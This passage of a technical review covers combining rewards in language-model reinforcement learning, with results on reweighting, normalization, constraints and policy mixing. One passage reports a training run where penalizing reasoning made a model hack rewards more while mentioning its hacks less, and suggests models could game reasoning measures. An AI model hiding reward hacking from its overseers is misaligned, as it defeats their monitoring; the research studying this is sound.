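The limit of 2 also assumes that the score contains only the two rewards. Under an ordinary KL penalty towards the SFT model, the entropy term cancels the recovered reward, log π, at the first step, leaving only the auxiliary reward in the score. If calls are unlikely under the SFT model, their covariance with log π will usually be negative, so the average log π starts to fall at any positive auxiliary weight. Some of this fall is unavoidable, since a model can't make a rare behaviour common without writing text that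 is unlikely under the SFT model, so a lower recovered reward on target queries doesn't prove damage.

### Why the sign can change during training

The covariance depends on the responses that the current model samples, and training changes those responses. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. If 5 percent of responses earn it, its standard deviation is 0.22. With a recovered reward of variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, the recovered reward falls only if the auxiliary reward's weight w is above 9.2. Once half the responses earn the auxiliary reward, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the limit drops to 4. If the correlation stays the same, a fixed weight of 6 therefore raises both rewards at first but lowers the recovered one later.

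The covariance can also change from negative to positive during training. In the pens example, the recovered rewards were 2.0 for a courteous guess, 0.5 for a curt answer with a call and 1.8 for a courteous answer with a call. Suppose the model currently gives these answers 50, 40 and 10 percent of the time. At an auxiliary weight of 2, the recovered reward has a covariance of about −0.10 with the sum. Its average first drops from 1.38 to about 1.35 as both answers with a call become more common and the guess becomes less common. The average then rises towards 1.8 as the courteous answer with a call replaces the curt one, so a developer who stopped training at the first drop would have stopped too early.

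### Nine ways to combine three rewards

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that systematic comparisons of multi-objective methods for language models were lacking. Lu and Jiang compared nine such methods. Five combine the rewards before computing an update: an equally weighted sum; a method that adapts the weights during training; a Lagrangian method that treats some rewards as constraints; smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which favours rewards furthest below their best value so far; and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, come from multi-task learning and balance the objectives' separate gradients or losses.

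The main test used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three rewards worth 0 or 1:

- Accuracy requires the final answer to match the reference.
- Clarity requires a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then".
- Conciseness requires the response to be shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

All of these rewards came from hand-written rules. The only reward in the study that didn't was a toxicity classifier, and none was recovered from demonstrations.

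Lu and Jiang first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone to see how much of any decline came from combining them. The drop in the table is the highest accuracy during training minus the final accuracy.

| Training reward | Final accuracy | Drop in accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
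| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

Accuracy under the weighted sum was still far higher than before training, so "interference" here means losing part of an earlier gain. Most of the conflict seems to come from conciseness. Training for accuracy alone also made most answers clear, but it left them more than four times as long as the weighted sum did. The conciseness reward also keeps favoring shorter responses, because as responses get shorter, they lower the average length that later ones have to beat. A fixed length limit would not reward further shortening once responses met it.

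With the same model, every method except PAMA lost at least 0.10 of its peak accuracy, and MGDA lost 0.42. PAMA avoided the loss only because it never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, PAMA again failed to learn the task, and only the plain weighted sum showed interference, with a drop of 0.20. The other seven methods improved all three objectives. Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave nearly the same split between the two model families.

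A common test for conflict is whether the objectives' gradients point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients mostly didn't, even in models where accuracy declined. This may be why methods that balance gradients did no better than simpler ones on Qwen2.5.

### Declines that the law misses

The clearest support for the covariance law comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test. Helpfulness, which the researchers measured by word count up to 150 words, had by far the smallest covariance with the combined score, and that covariance was negative on about 42 percent of training prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following improved by 0.19.

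But on MATH-500, test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though the covariance of accuracy with the score was negative on fewer than 1 percent of training prompts. In XSum, a news summarization task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 despite a positive average covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward that rises at every step should also rise over the whole run.

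Perhaps the law describes the training prompts while the accuracy figures come from other problems. Training used only 300 of the 500 problems, and at 32 prompts per step the model would have seen each one about 34 times in 315 steps. It could have kept solving those problems with shorter and shorter answers while getting worse at new ones.

Real training also differs from the idealized step, because all responses share the model's weights and the optimizer doesn't follow the step exactly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a similar covariance formula for changes in a model's entropy and found that it correlated only weakly with the actual changes during training. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice.

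The restriction to training prompts matters even more for the chat assistant. If training includes requests for condolence letters and every letter gets the same auxiliary reward, the covariance between the recovered reward and the sum on those prompts equals the recovered reward's variance, which can't be negative. Without such requests in training, the law makes no prediction about the letters, so they could get worse even if the covariance on calculator questions is positive.

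### Raising the weight of a reward in trouble

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a controller called COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting. After each update, it does the following:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between each reward and how strongly the update favours each response.
2. Average this over the batch and smooth it over recent batches.
3. If the result is below a chosen target, raise that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall.

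COVER never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. The table shows results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base as the accuracy target increases. Each row is the average of three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop in accuracy | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
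| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, final accuracy with COVER was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum. The model still did worse than when it trained on accuracy alone, and its answers became less concise. At a target of 0.15, COVER didn't help.

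The smoothed covariance for accuracy normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 and never reached the targets of 0.20 and above. In runs with those targets, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, much like a fixed schedule that gradually increases it. Such a schedule might work equally well, but the published MATH-500 results don't include one. The IFEval results do include a comparison with weights fixed at COVER's own averages. COVER was better at following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

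A low covariance can simply mean that the model has nearly mastered an objective, so its responses differ little on that reward. On GSM8K, COVER raised the accuracy weight on 77 percent of steps even though accuracy was only levelling off. This did little harm, as accuracy ended at 0.830, compared with 0.848 for the weighted sum.

COVER works best against gradual declines. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER, compared with 0.141 without it, though the output was again less concise. COVER didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where coverage fell by almost half within ten steps, before the weights had changed much. The best target also depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but with a target of 0.40, accuracy at step 210 was only 0.160, about half that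 of the weighted sum.

### Why the same training hurts one model and not another

The difference between model families also appeared in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, while Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500.

Lu and Jiang's account relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which relates the steepness of an objective to how far the model is from the best possible value. With V as the average combined score and V* as its maximum, the condition is

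½ ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ (V* − V)

If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while the score is far below its maximum, so training won't stall there. The researchers' estimate of μ increases with the probability that the model already gives the best response, the score of that response, and how well the gradients of its tokens reinforce one another. On this account, a model for which these are low may get stuck near responses that satisfy the easy objectives, such as brevity, without solving the problem.

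This is a hypothesis about Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, because Lu and Jiang didn't measure μ for either model. They acknowledge that some of the terms take too much computation to calculate for modern models. The estimate is also hard to apply to long text. If the best response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004, which makes the positive part of the estimate tiny. The proof also has a gap, because it gives a lower bound on the length of the gradient, while the condition requires one on the squared length. Lu and Jiang point out that even with a favourable μ, one reward can fall while the combined score rises.

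Response length may be a simpler explanation. On four of the five larger models, responses shrank to about 100 tokens and accuracy declined. Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens after training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum showed interference, and it shortened responses to about 210 tokens. Accuracy may decline when responses become too short to work through the problem, and models may differ mainly in how readily their responses shorten. An experiment that held length fixed could test this.

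### What other studies found in 2026

Several other papers describe conflicts between rewards under a weighted sum. According to *GD²PO* (2026), a response that is above average on one reward and below average on another can contribute little to the update because the two signals cancel, so the method discards responses whose rewards disagree severely. *SAW* (2026) reports that a model learns some rewards sooner than others, and random variation in the rewards it has already learned can then obscure the signal from the rest. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines policies instead of summing rewards.

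#### Predicting conflict before training

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can predict interference. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other qualities and trained models with a version of DPO that accepts different weights. Before training, they measured how strongly scores for the two qualities correlated across the SFT model's responses, and how often the preferred answer differed between them in the preference data.

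The predictions were mostly right on HelpSteer, a dataset rated by people. Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.98 and with coherence at 0.91, and both rewards in each pair improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers 77 percent of the time, and no weight improved both. Their correlation was slightly positive (0.16), so the rate of disagreement predicted the result better here.

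The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Honesty, instruction following and truthfulness all got worse at every weight, even though their correlations with helpfulness were between 0.81 and 0.88. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, both scores in each pair rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so some of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text rather than from the objectives.

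The covariance law concerns differences among responses to the same prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez used one response per prompt, so they didn't test the law directly. A correlation across prompts can be high just because some prompts are easier to answer well. For calculator calls, a developer would need to measure differences among responses to the same prompt.

#### Correcting for overlap between rewards

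Rewards that usually rise together can also conflict if a developer tries to correct for the overlap. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that a weighted sum double-counts whatever two rewards have in common. Their method removes the correlation before applying the weights. For rewards rescaled to a variance of 1, they use the same formula as Lu and Jiang for each reward's covariance with the sum.

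When two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger, this correction makes the smaller weight negative if the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the correlation between accuracy and correct formatting was about 0.98, so the correction changed the accuracy weight to 2.94 and the formatting weight to −2.01. The formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

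Given that correlation, the covariance law would have predicted that the formatting reward would rise at first, because its covariance with the corrected score is −2.01 + 0.98 × 2.94, or about 0.87. But Olaleye and colleagues measured the correlation over a whole batch, and the covariance could have a different sign among answers to a single problem. For instance, if every sampled answer to a problem is correct, their corrected scores differ only because of the negative weight on formatting.

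On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, the correction raised the combined training reward by nearly 4 percent compared with *GDPO* (2026), which normalizes each reward separately. However, accuracy on new examples was slightly lower.

#### A more successful gradient method

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*ORPG*, 2026) had more success with gradients than Lu and Jiang did. Their method computes a separate gradient for each reward. When two gradients agree, it reduces the dominance of the larger one, and when they conflict, it removes the opposing parts. If one objective has priority, the method leaves its gradient unchanged.

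Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained for helpfulness and safety in one experiment, and for correct and short mathematical answers in another. Compared with GRPO on the combined reward, the average helpfulness score was 5.59 instead of 5.11, and the safety score was 6.90 instead of 6.41. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 66.7 percent instead of 60.7, but responses averaged 2,554 tokens instead of 1,568. The mathematics result therefore reflects a different balance between accuracy and length as well as any reduction in conflict.

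These results are compatible with the failures on Qwen2.5, because Fang, Zhao and colleagues used a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3 models rarely showed interference in Lu and Jiang's tests. The length rewards were also very different. In *ORPG*, the length reward had a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens and affected only correct answers, so the model gained nothing by giving a short wrong answer or by shortening an answer already within the limit.

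## How should the auxiliary reward be designed and weighted?

Design details such as *ORPG*'s fixed length limit determine which behaviour an auxiliary reward encourages, and in some experiments they mattered more than the reward's weight. The weight still matters because a bonus can be so small next to the recovered reward that it has almost no effect on training.

### Paying only on target queries

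A developer can set the auxiliary reward to zero on all but the target queries, which in theory leaves other responses, such as condolence letters, unchanged. To do this with ordinary chat prompts, the developer would have to label the target queries by hand or train a classifier to find them. If the classifier mislabels a request for a condolence letter as a target query, a bonus of 1 for calling the calculator, combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.25, multiplies the odds of a calculator call in that letter by about 55.

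An auxiliary reward of zero isn't always best for other queries, because it doesn't discourage the model from making the calls it learned to make on target queries. A small penalty for needless calls, like the 0.2 in *ARCHER*, can prevent this if training includes prompts that don't need a call, such as "2 + 2".

Instead of switching a reward on or off, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, vary the weights from prompt to prompt. They score the preferred response to each prompt with every reward model, then turn the scores r₁, r₂ and so on into weights:

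weight of reward k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much weight the highest score gets. A small network then learns to predict the weights from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues reason that people preferred a response because it had the right balance of qualities for that prompt, so its scores show which qualities mattered.

This would work badly for the calculator if the preferred responses were the assistant's existing demonstrations. None of them contains a calculator call, so a reward for calls would score them low on every prompt, and the network would learn to give that reward little weight even on the pens question. The formula also never gives a reward zero weight. With scores of 2 and 0 and a τ of 1, the second reward still gets 12 percent of the weight.

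### Capping the reward

If every calculator call earns another point, the model can raise its score by making more calls. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.25, this reward makes a response with five calls e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as an otherwise equally likely response with none. Capping the total reward at 1 limits that factor to e⁴, or about 55, however many calls the response contains. More generally, a reward between 0 and C can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(C/β), where β is the weight on the penalty.

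A cap limits the damage from a badly written reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. The model can still collect the full bonus by sending 2 + 2 to the calculator and then guessing the number of pens.

### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

A reward for the final answer alone leaves the model free to reach it in any way, but gives the training program nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time and the program samples 16 responses to each prompt, only about 15 percent of prompts will have a success to reinforce. Rewarding intermediate steps gives the program something to reinforce earlier, but the model can learn to take the steps without solving the problem. In *ARCHER*, a response that computes 347 + 28 and copies the result earns the full tool reward even if the answer is wrong, and it scores lower than a correct response only because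 a separate reward covers the final answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied what happens to written reasoning when only the answer counts. They used two measures:

- Causal importance: they cut the reasoning off at successive points, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
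- Sufficiency: they delete any statement of the answer, then have a second model answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17, often while accuracy rose. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

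Yu and colleagues then added one measure or the other to the answer reward, with a weight of 1. The reasoning became clearer and had more influence on the answer, while accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other as well. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

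This auxiliary reward worked even though it didn't depend on a correct answer. A clear argument for a wrong answer earned as much as a correct answer with unusable reasoning. But the reward couldn't help the model learn to solve puzzles it almost always failed. Demonstrations helped more on eight of the hard puzzle types. After SFT on a few hundred worked explanations from a stronger model, reinforcement learning reached an accuracy of at least 0.5, compared with about 0.3 without them.

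Google had a worse result with a penalty that affected written reasoning. Its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), included an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs of hacking tracked the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

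In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. Leaving out a few words was an easier way to avoid the penalty than giving up the shortcut. Leaving out reasoning doesn't help in the same way under the measures Yu and colleagues used, because those measures test what the reasoning contributes. But a model might still game them by holding back the deciding step until the end, which could raise the measured causal importance of its reasoning.

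### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives credit for intermediate steps without changing which responses are best. The developer chooses a function Φ of the text so far, and each step earns an extra

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

These terms cancel over a whole response, as they do for the shaped rewards that IRL can't tell apart.

Suppose Φ is 0.5 once the response contains a valid calculator call and 0 before that. Completing the first call adds 0.5 to the reward, a second call adds nothing, and the final token subtracts the 0.5. *ARCHER* gives 0.2 for making a call but does not subtract it later.

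The guarantee holds only if Φ depends solely on the text so far and is zero for every finished response, including one that stops at the length limit. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the extra reward has to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When a calculator inserts text, s′ must be the state in which the model resumes, or the terms won't cancel. Mistakes here can change what the model is rewarded for. If the code omits the final deduction, for example, every response with a call keeps 0.5, which multiplies its odds by 7.4 under a KL penalty of weight 0.25.

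Shaping also helps language models less than one might hope. GRPO usually scores each response as a whole, and shaping adds the same total to every response to a prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes it. In the REINFORCE update, the token that completes a call gets credit for all the reward still to come, so the later loss offsets the gain of 0.5. Shaping is more useful when a critic estimates future reward, because the critic can learn from the early reward before it can predict the outcome.

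### When one reward drowns out the other

Demonstrations don't fix the scale of the recovered reward, and summing it over hundreds of tokens can make it vary widely. Suppose its standard deviation across responses to a prompt is 20. The auxiliary reward is 1 for a correct calculator call and 0 otherwise, and half the responses earn it, so its standard deviation is 0.5. With equal weights, GRPO subtracts the average combined reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 20, so a correct call raises a response's advantage by only 0.05. If the two rewards are independent and the recovered reward follows a bell curve, a random response with the call has a higher combined reward than a random one without it 51 percent of the time. Training would need a huge number of samples for the bonus to have a reliable effect.

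A weight of 40 would give the two rewards equal influence on this prompt, but not on others. If each token adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the recovered reward, the total has a standard deviation of 20 for responses of 400 tokens but only 5 for responses of 25 tokens. At a weight of 40, the bonus would count four times as much as the recovered reward on the short responses.

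The problem mainly affects an explicit recovered reward, such as the score from a separate reward model, because the log π in an ordinary KL penalty mostly cancels early in training.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

*GDPO* puts the rewards on a common scale before summing them. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses and computes

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

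for each reward r_k. It then takes the weighted sum, A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, and normalizes once more:

final A = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

The second normalization runs over the whole batch (all the responses to all the prompts in one update) rather than over each group. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Each group already averages zero, so the batch does too, and this step only divides every value by the same number. This scaling keeps updates from growing as a developer adds rewards, and without it training occasionally failed to converge.

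GRPO normalizes the sum of the rewards instead, which discards information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing, GRPO gives the second a value of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. *GDPO* gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 0.5, normalizing each reward separately would give both a standard deviation of 1.

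The paper's tool-use experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples. One reward, between −3 and 3, compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones, and the other was 1 for the right output format and 0 otherwise. The table shows average percentages over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
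| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| | *GDPO* | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | *GDPO* | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The gains over GRPO are consistent but modest. The smaller model never learned the format when trained without dividing by the standard deviation. Unequal scales can't fully explain this failure, because ordinary GRPO also adds the two rewards at their original scales.

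In a programming experiment with separate rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors, *GDPO* and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but *GDPO* produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks. None of the experiments used a recovered reward.

Normalization magnifies differences that may not matter. If the recovered rewards of 16 condolence letters differ by a few hundredths, *GDPO* stretches them to the same spread as scores that differ by 20. If only one response in 16 earns the bonus, that response's normalized bonus is 3.75. The bonus's effective weight also changes as the model learns, because dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the bonus by 4.6 when 5 percent of responses earn it and by 2 when half do. Training therefore no longer maximizes one fixed sum, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies exactly.

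### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Two rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to earn. Another experiment in the same paper trained models to solve competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of the length reward within 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. All three models tested ended with lower accuracy on AIME problems than before this training, under both GRPO and GDPO.

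Lowering the weight on length hardly helped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table gives percentages for the same model on AIME and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Length reward | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME overlong | AMC accuracy | AMC overlong |
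|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 57.2 |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| Any short answer | *GDPO* | 53.1 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 0.3 |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| Correct short answers only | *GDPO* | 57.7 | 12.3 | 85.9 | 3.8 |

With gating and *GDPO* together, the model became more accurate than before training and still wrote far fewer overlong answers. Changing the length reward's weight also had a more predictable effect once that reward was conditional. The length limit became looser, since short wrong answers no longer received any reward.

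Gating a bonus on correctness doesn't ensure that the rewarded step was necessary. In *MetaForge*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that can write new tools while it works. A correct answer earns 1, plus up to 1 for speed compared with the other correct attempts and up to 1 for building a tool and using one it built earlier. Wrong answers receive only a format reward of plus or minus 0.2, which also applies to correct ones. A correct answer without any tools can therefore earn at most 2.2. One that needlessly builds and uses tools can earn 2.2 even if it is the slowest, and more if it isn't. The gate prevents the agent from giving up correctness for the bonus, but the reward can still favour unnecessary tool use.

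A developer could give the calculator bonus only when the recovered reward is above a threshold, even for tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter. An insulting answer with a perfect calculator call would then earn no bonus. The recovered reward would have to exclude the call's tokens, because a call marker with a log-probability of −13.8 could put every answer with a call below the threshold. A strict threshold also treats an answer just below it the same as a terrible one.

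### A floor under the recovered reward

Constrained training applies the threshold to the average instead of to each response. The developer maximizes the auxiliary reward A, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average recovered reward R at or above a floor b. Safe RLHF has the same structure. It maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains.

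The standard method turns the condition into a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains on

average of [A + λ(R − b)] − β × KL divergence from the SFT model

After each update to the model, the program adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (b − average R))

If the floor is 1.5, the current average is 1.35 and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.015. It falls when the average is above the floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same combined reward for several objectives, with fixed weights on some and multipliers that change during training on those with limits. COVER also raises weights during training, but in response to a low covariance instead of a low average.

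A derivation in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows why this adjustment goes in the right direction. When λ increases slightly, the optimal policy's average R rises at a rate of

(average variance of R among responses to the same prompt) / β

This rate can't be negative, so a higher multiplier λ never lowers the average recovered reward R at the optimum. If all the responses to each prompt have the same R, the rate is zero and no multiplier can raise the average. The method also removes the scale problem, because multiplying both R and the floor by ten makes the required λ ten times smaller.

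The paper tested the method on about 74,000 training examples from a safety dataset, each with two candidate answers to choose between. The aim was to raise a learned safety score while keeping a helpfulness score above −0.647. Safety rose from −1.900 to −1.603, and helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor. On about 7,000 new examples, helpfulness was −0.629, which met the constraint. But both scores improved together, so this is an easier case than teaching a new skill that conflicts with old behaviour.

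A policy can also meet a floor on the average score while giving some bad responses. If nine in ten answers score 1.8 and the rest score −1.2, the average is 1.5, which satisfies the floor. Some successors to Safe RLHF therefore require high confidence that the limit holds, or constrain the whole distribution of scores. For the chat assistant, a separate floor for other queries would prevent good arithmetic scores from offsetting worse letters.

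According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the theoretical guarantees for the multiplier λ apply only to an average over the policies from the whole run, and averaging the parameters of a large model in this way isn't useful. The paper instead proposes a penalty with a fixed coefficient that applies only while the model violates the limit. For a floor b on R, the penalty would be a constant times max(0, b − average R). The developer no longer has to wait for λ to adapt, but has to choose a constant large enough to enforce the floor.

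### Aiming for the level of the demonstrations

Training can also over-optimize a learned reward, raising it past the point where it still tracks what the developer wanted. Moskovitz and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by finding that point for each reward and adjusting multipliers to keep the reward near it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding the point by training models on the reward without a KL penalty and looking for where a more trusted reward model's scores start to fall. It also reports that the original way of limiting the multipliers made them adapt too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met the constraint.

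Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search by using demonstrations as the target. Their method, reward calibration from demonstration (RCfD), gives a response y the score

−(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²

where y_d is the demonstration for prompt x. The best possible score is zero, which a response gets by earning the same reward as the demonstration, even if its wording is completely different.

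The first RCfD experiment trained Llama 2 to continue Wikipedia articles. The reward was the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the model, so the results bear directly on rewards that come from a language model. Maximizing this reward raised the average to −0.19 at a length of 300 tokens, equivalent to a probability of 0.83 per token. This was higher than the average for human text, and the output was repetitive and unnatural. With RCfD, the average came within 1 percent of the human level, and another language model's rating of naturalness was 0.32, compared with 0.20 before training.

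The researchers also combined a learned reward for good summaries with a hand-written penalty for length. They calibrated each reward to the demonstrations separately and rescaled it before adding the two, so they had no relative weight to tune. A language model rated the outputs and the demonstrations on success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity, and the table's last column adds up the differences between their ratings.

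| Training | Summary reward | Length in tokens | Difference from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 1.02 |
| Summary reward only | 5.64 | 95 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | 4.68 | 50 | 0.30 |
| RCfD with both rewards | 4.23 | 39 | 0.30 |

RCfD matched the weighted sum in the last column without a search for the right weight. That weight was 0.005 per token, which is small because a length in tokens is a much larger number than a summary score of about 4.

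The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it penalizes a response for scoring higher than the demonstration as much as for scoring lower. For the calculator, a developer should calibrate only the recovered reward. None of the demonstrations contains a calculator call, so calibrating the auxiliary reward to them would train the model not to use the calculator.

Squaring also increases the penalty for unfamiliar text. If the demonstration scores 2.0 and the call marker lowers a courteous answer from 1.8 to −12.0, the penalty is 14² = 196 before any rescaling, so the bonus for the call would have to exceed 196. Excluding the call's tokens from the recovered reward reduces the penalty to 0.04, but the auxiliary reward alone then has to score how the model writes the call.

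## Can the new capability be combined after training instead?

Training on a sum of rewards fixes the balance between them during training, so a developer who chose a bad balance has to train again. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when the assistant answers. In theory this reaches the same optimum, and the developer can change the balance at any time or turn off the calculator for requests that don't need it, such as writing a condolence letter. In practice, combining policies introduces its own errors.

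### Multiplying policies

Let π be the SFT model and π_k the best policy for reward r_k under a KL penalty of weight β. As before,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(r_k(x, y)/β)

Now raise each policy to a power w_k and multiply the results. If the powers add up to 1, the copies of π combine into a single π:

∏ π_k(y|x)^(w_k) ∝ π(y|x) exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y)/β)

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards, so no further training is necessary. If the powers add up to W rather than 1, the product needs an extra factor of π^(1 − W). *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) also derives this general form.

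Adding the calculator requires training only one new policy, because the SFT model already encodes the recovered reward. Combining π with a tool-trained policy in the proportions 1 − w and w gives π exp(w r_aux/β). In the pens example, training with a β of 0.25 raised the chance of a correct call from 5 to 74 percent. Setting w to 0.5 gives 28 percent, the same as training with a β of 0.5, and setting w to 0 gives the SFT model.

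The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens. A program can therefore combine policies by taking a weighted sum of their logits before sampling the next token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this multi-objective decoding in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

The weights can misrepresent how much each reward counts. If the developer trained one policy with half the KL penalty of another, its reward counts double at the same weight. Multiplying the policies' probabilities can also keep a token rare if one policy almost never produces it. Suppose the SFT model gives the call marker a probability of one in a million and the tool-trained policy gives it one half. Changing w would then have little effect over most of its range. If the two policies agree about the relative odds of all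 other tokens, the marker's combined probability is 0.1 percent at a w of 0.5, 20 percent at 0.9 and 50 percent at 1.

### Why adding logits is only approximate

The product formula applies to whole responses, while adding logits multiplies the policies one token at a time. Suppose again that one SFT answer in ten begins with "Let" and half of those go on to make the call. With a w of 0.5, adding logits produces a call in 33 percent of answers instead of the correct 28. The error comes from the first token. The two policies assign different probabilities to what follows "Let", and the exact product makes "Let" less likely for that reason, but adding logits does not.

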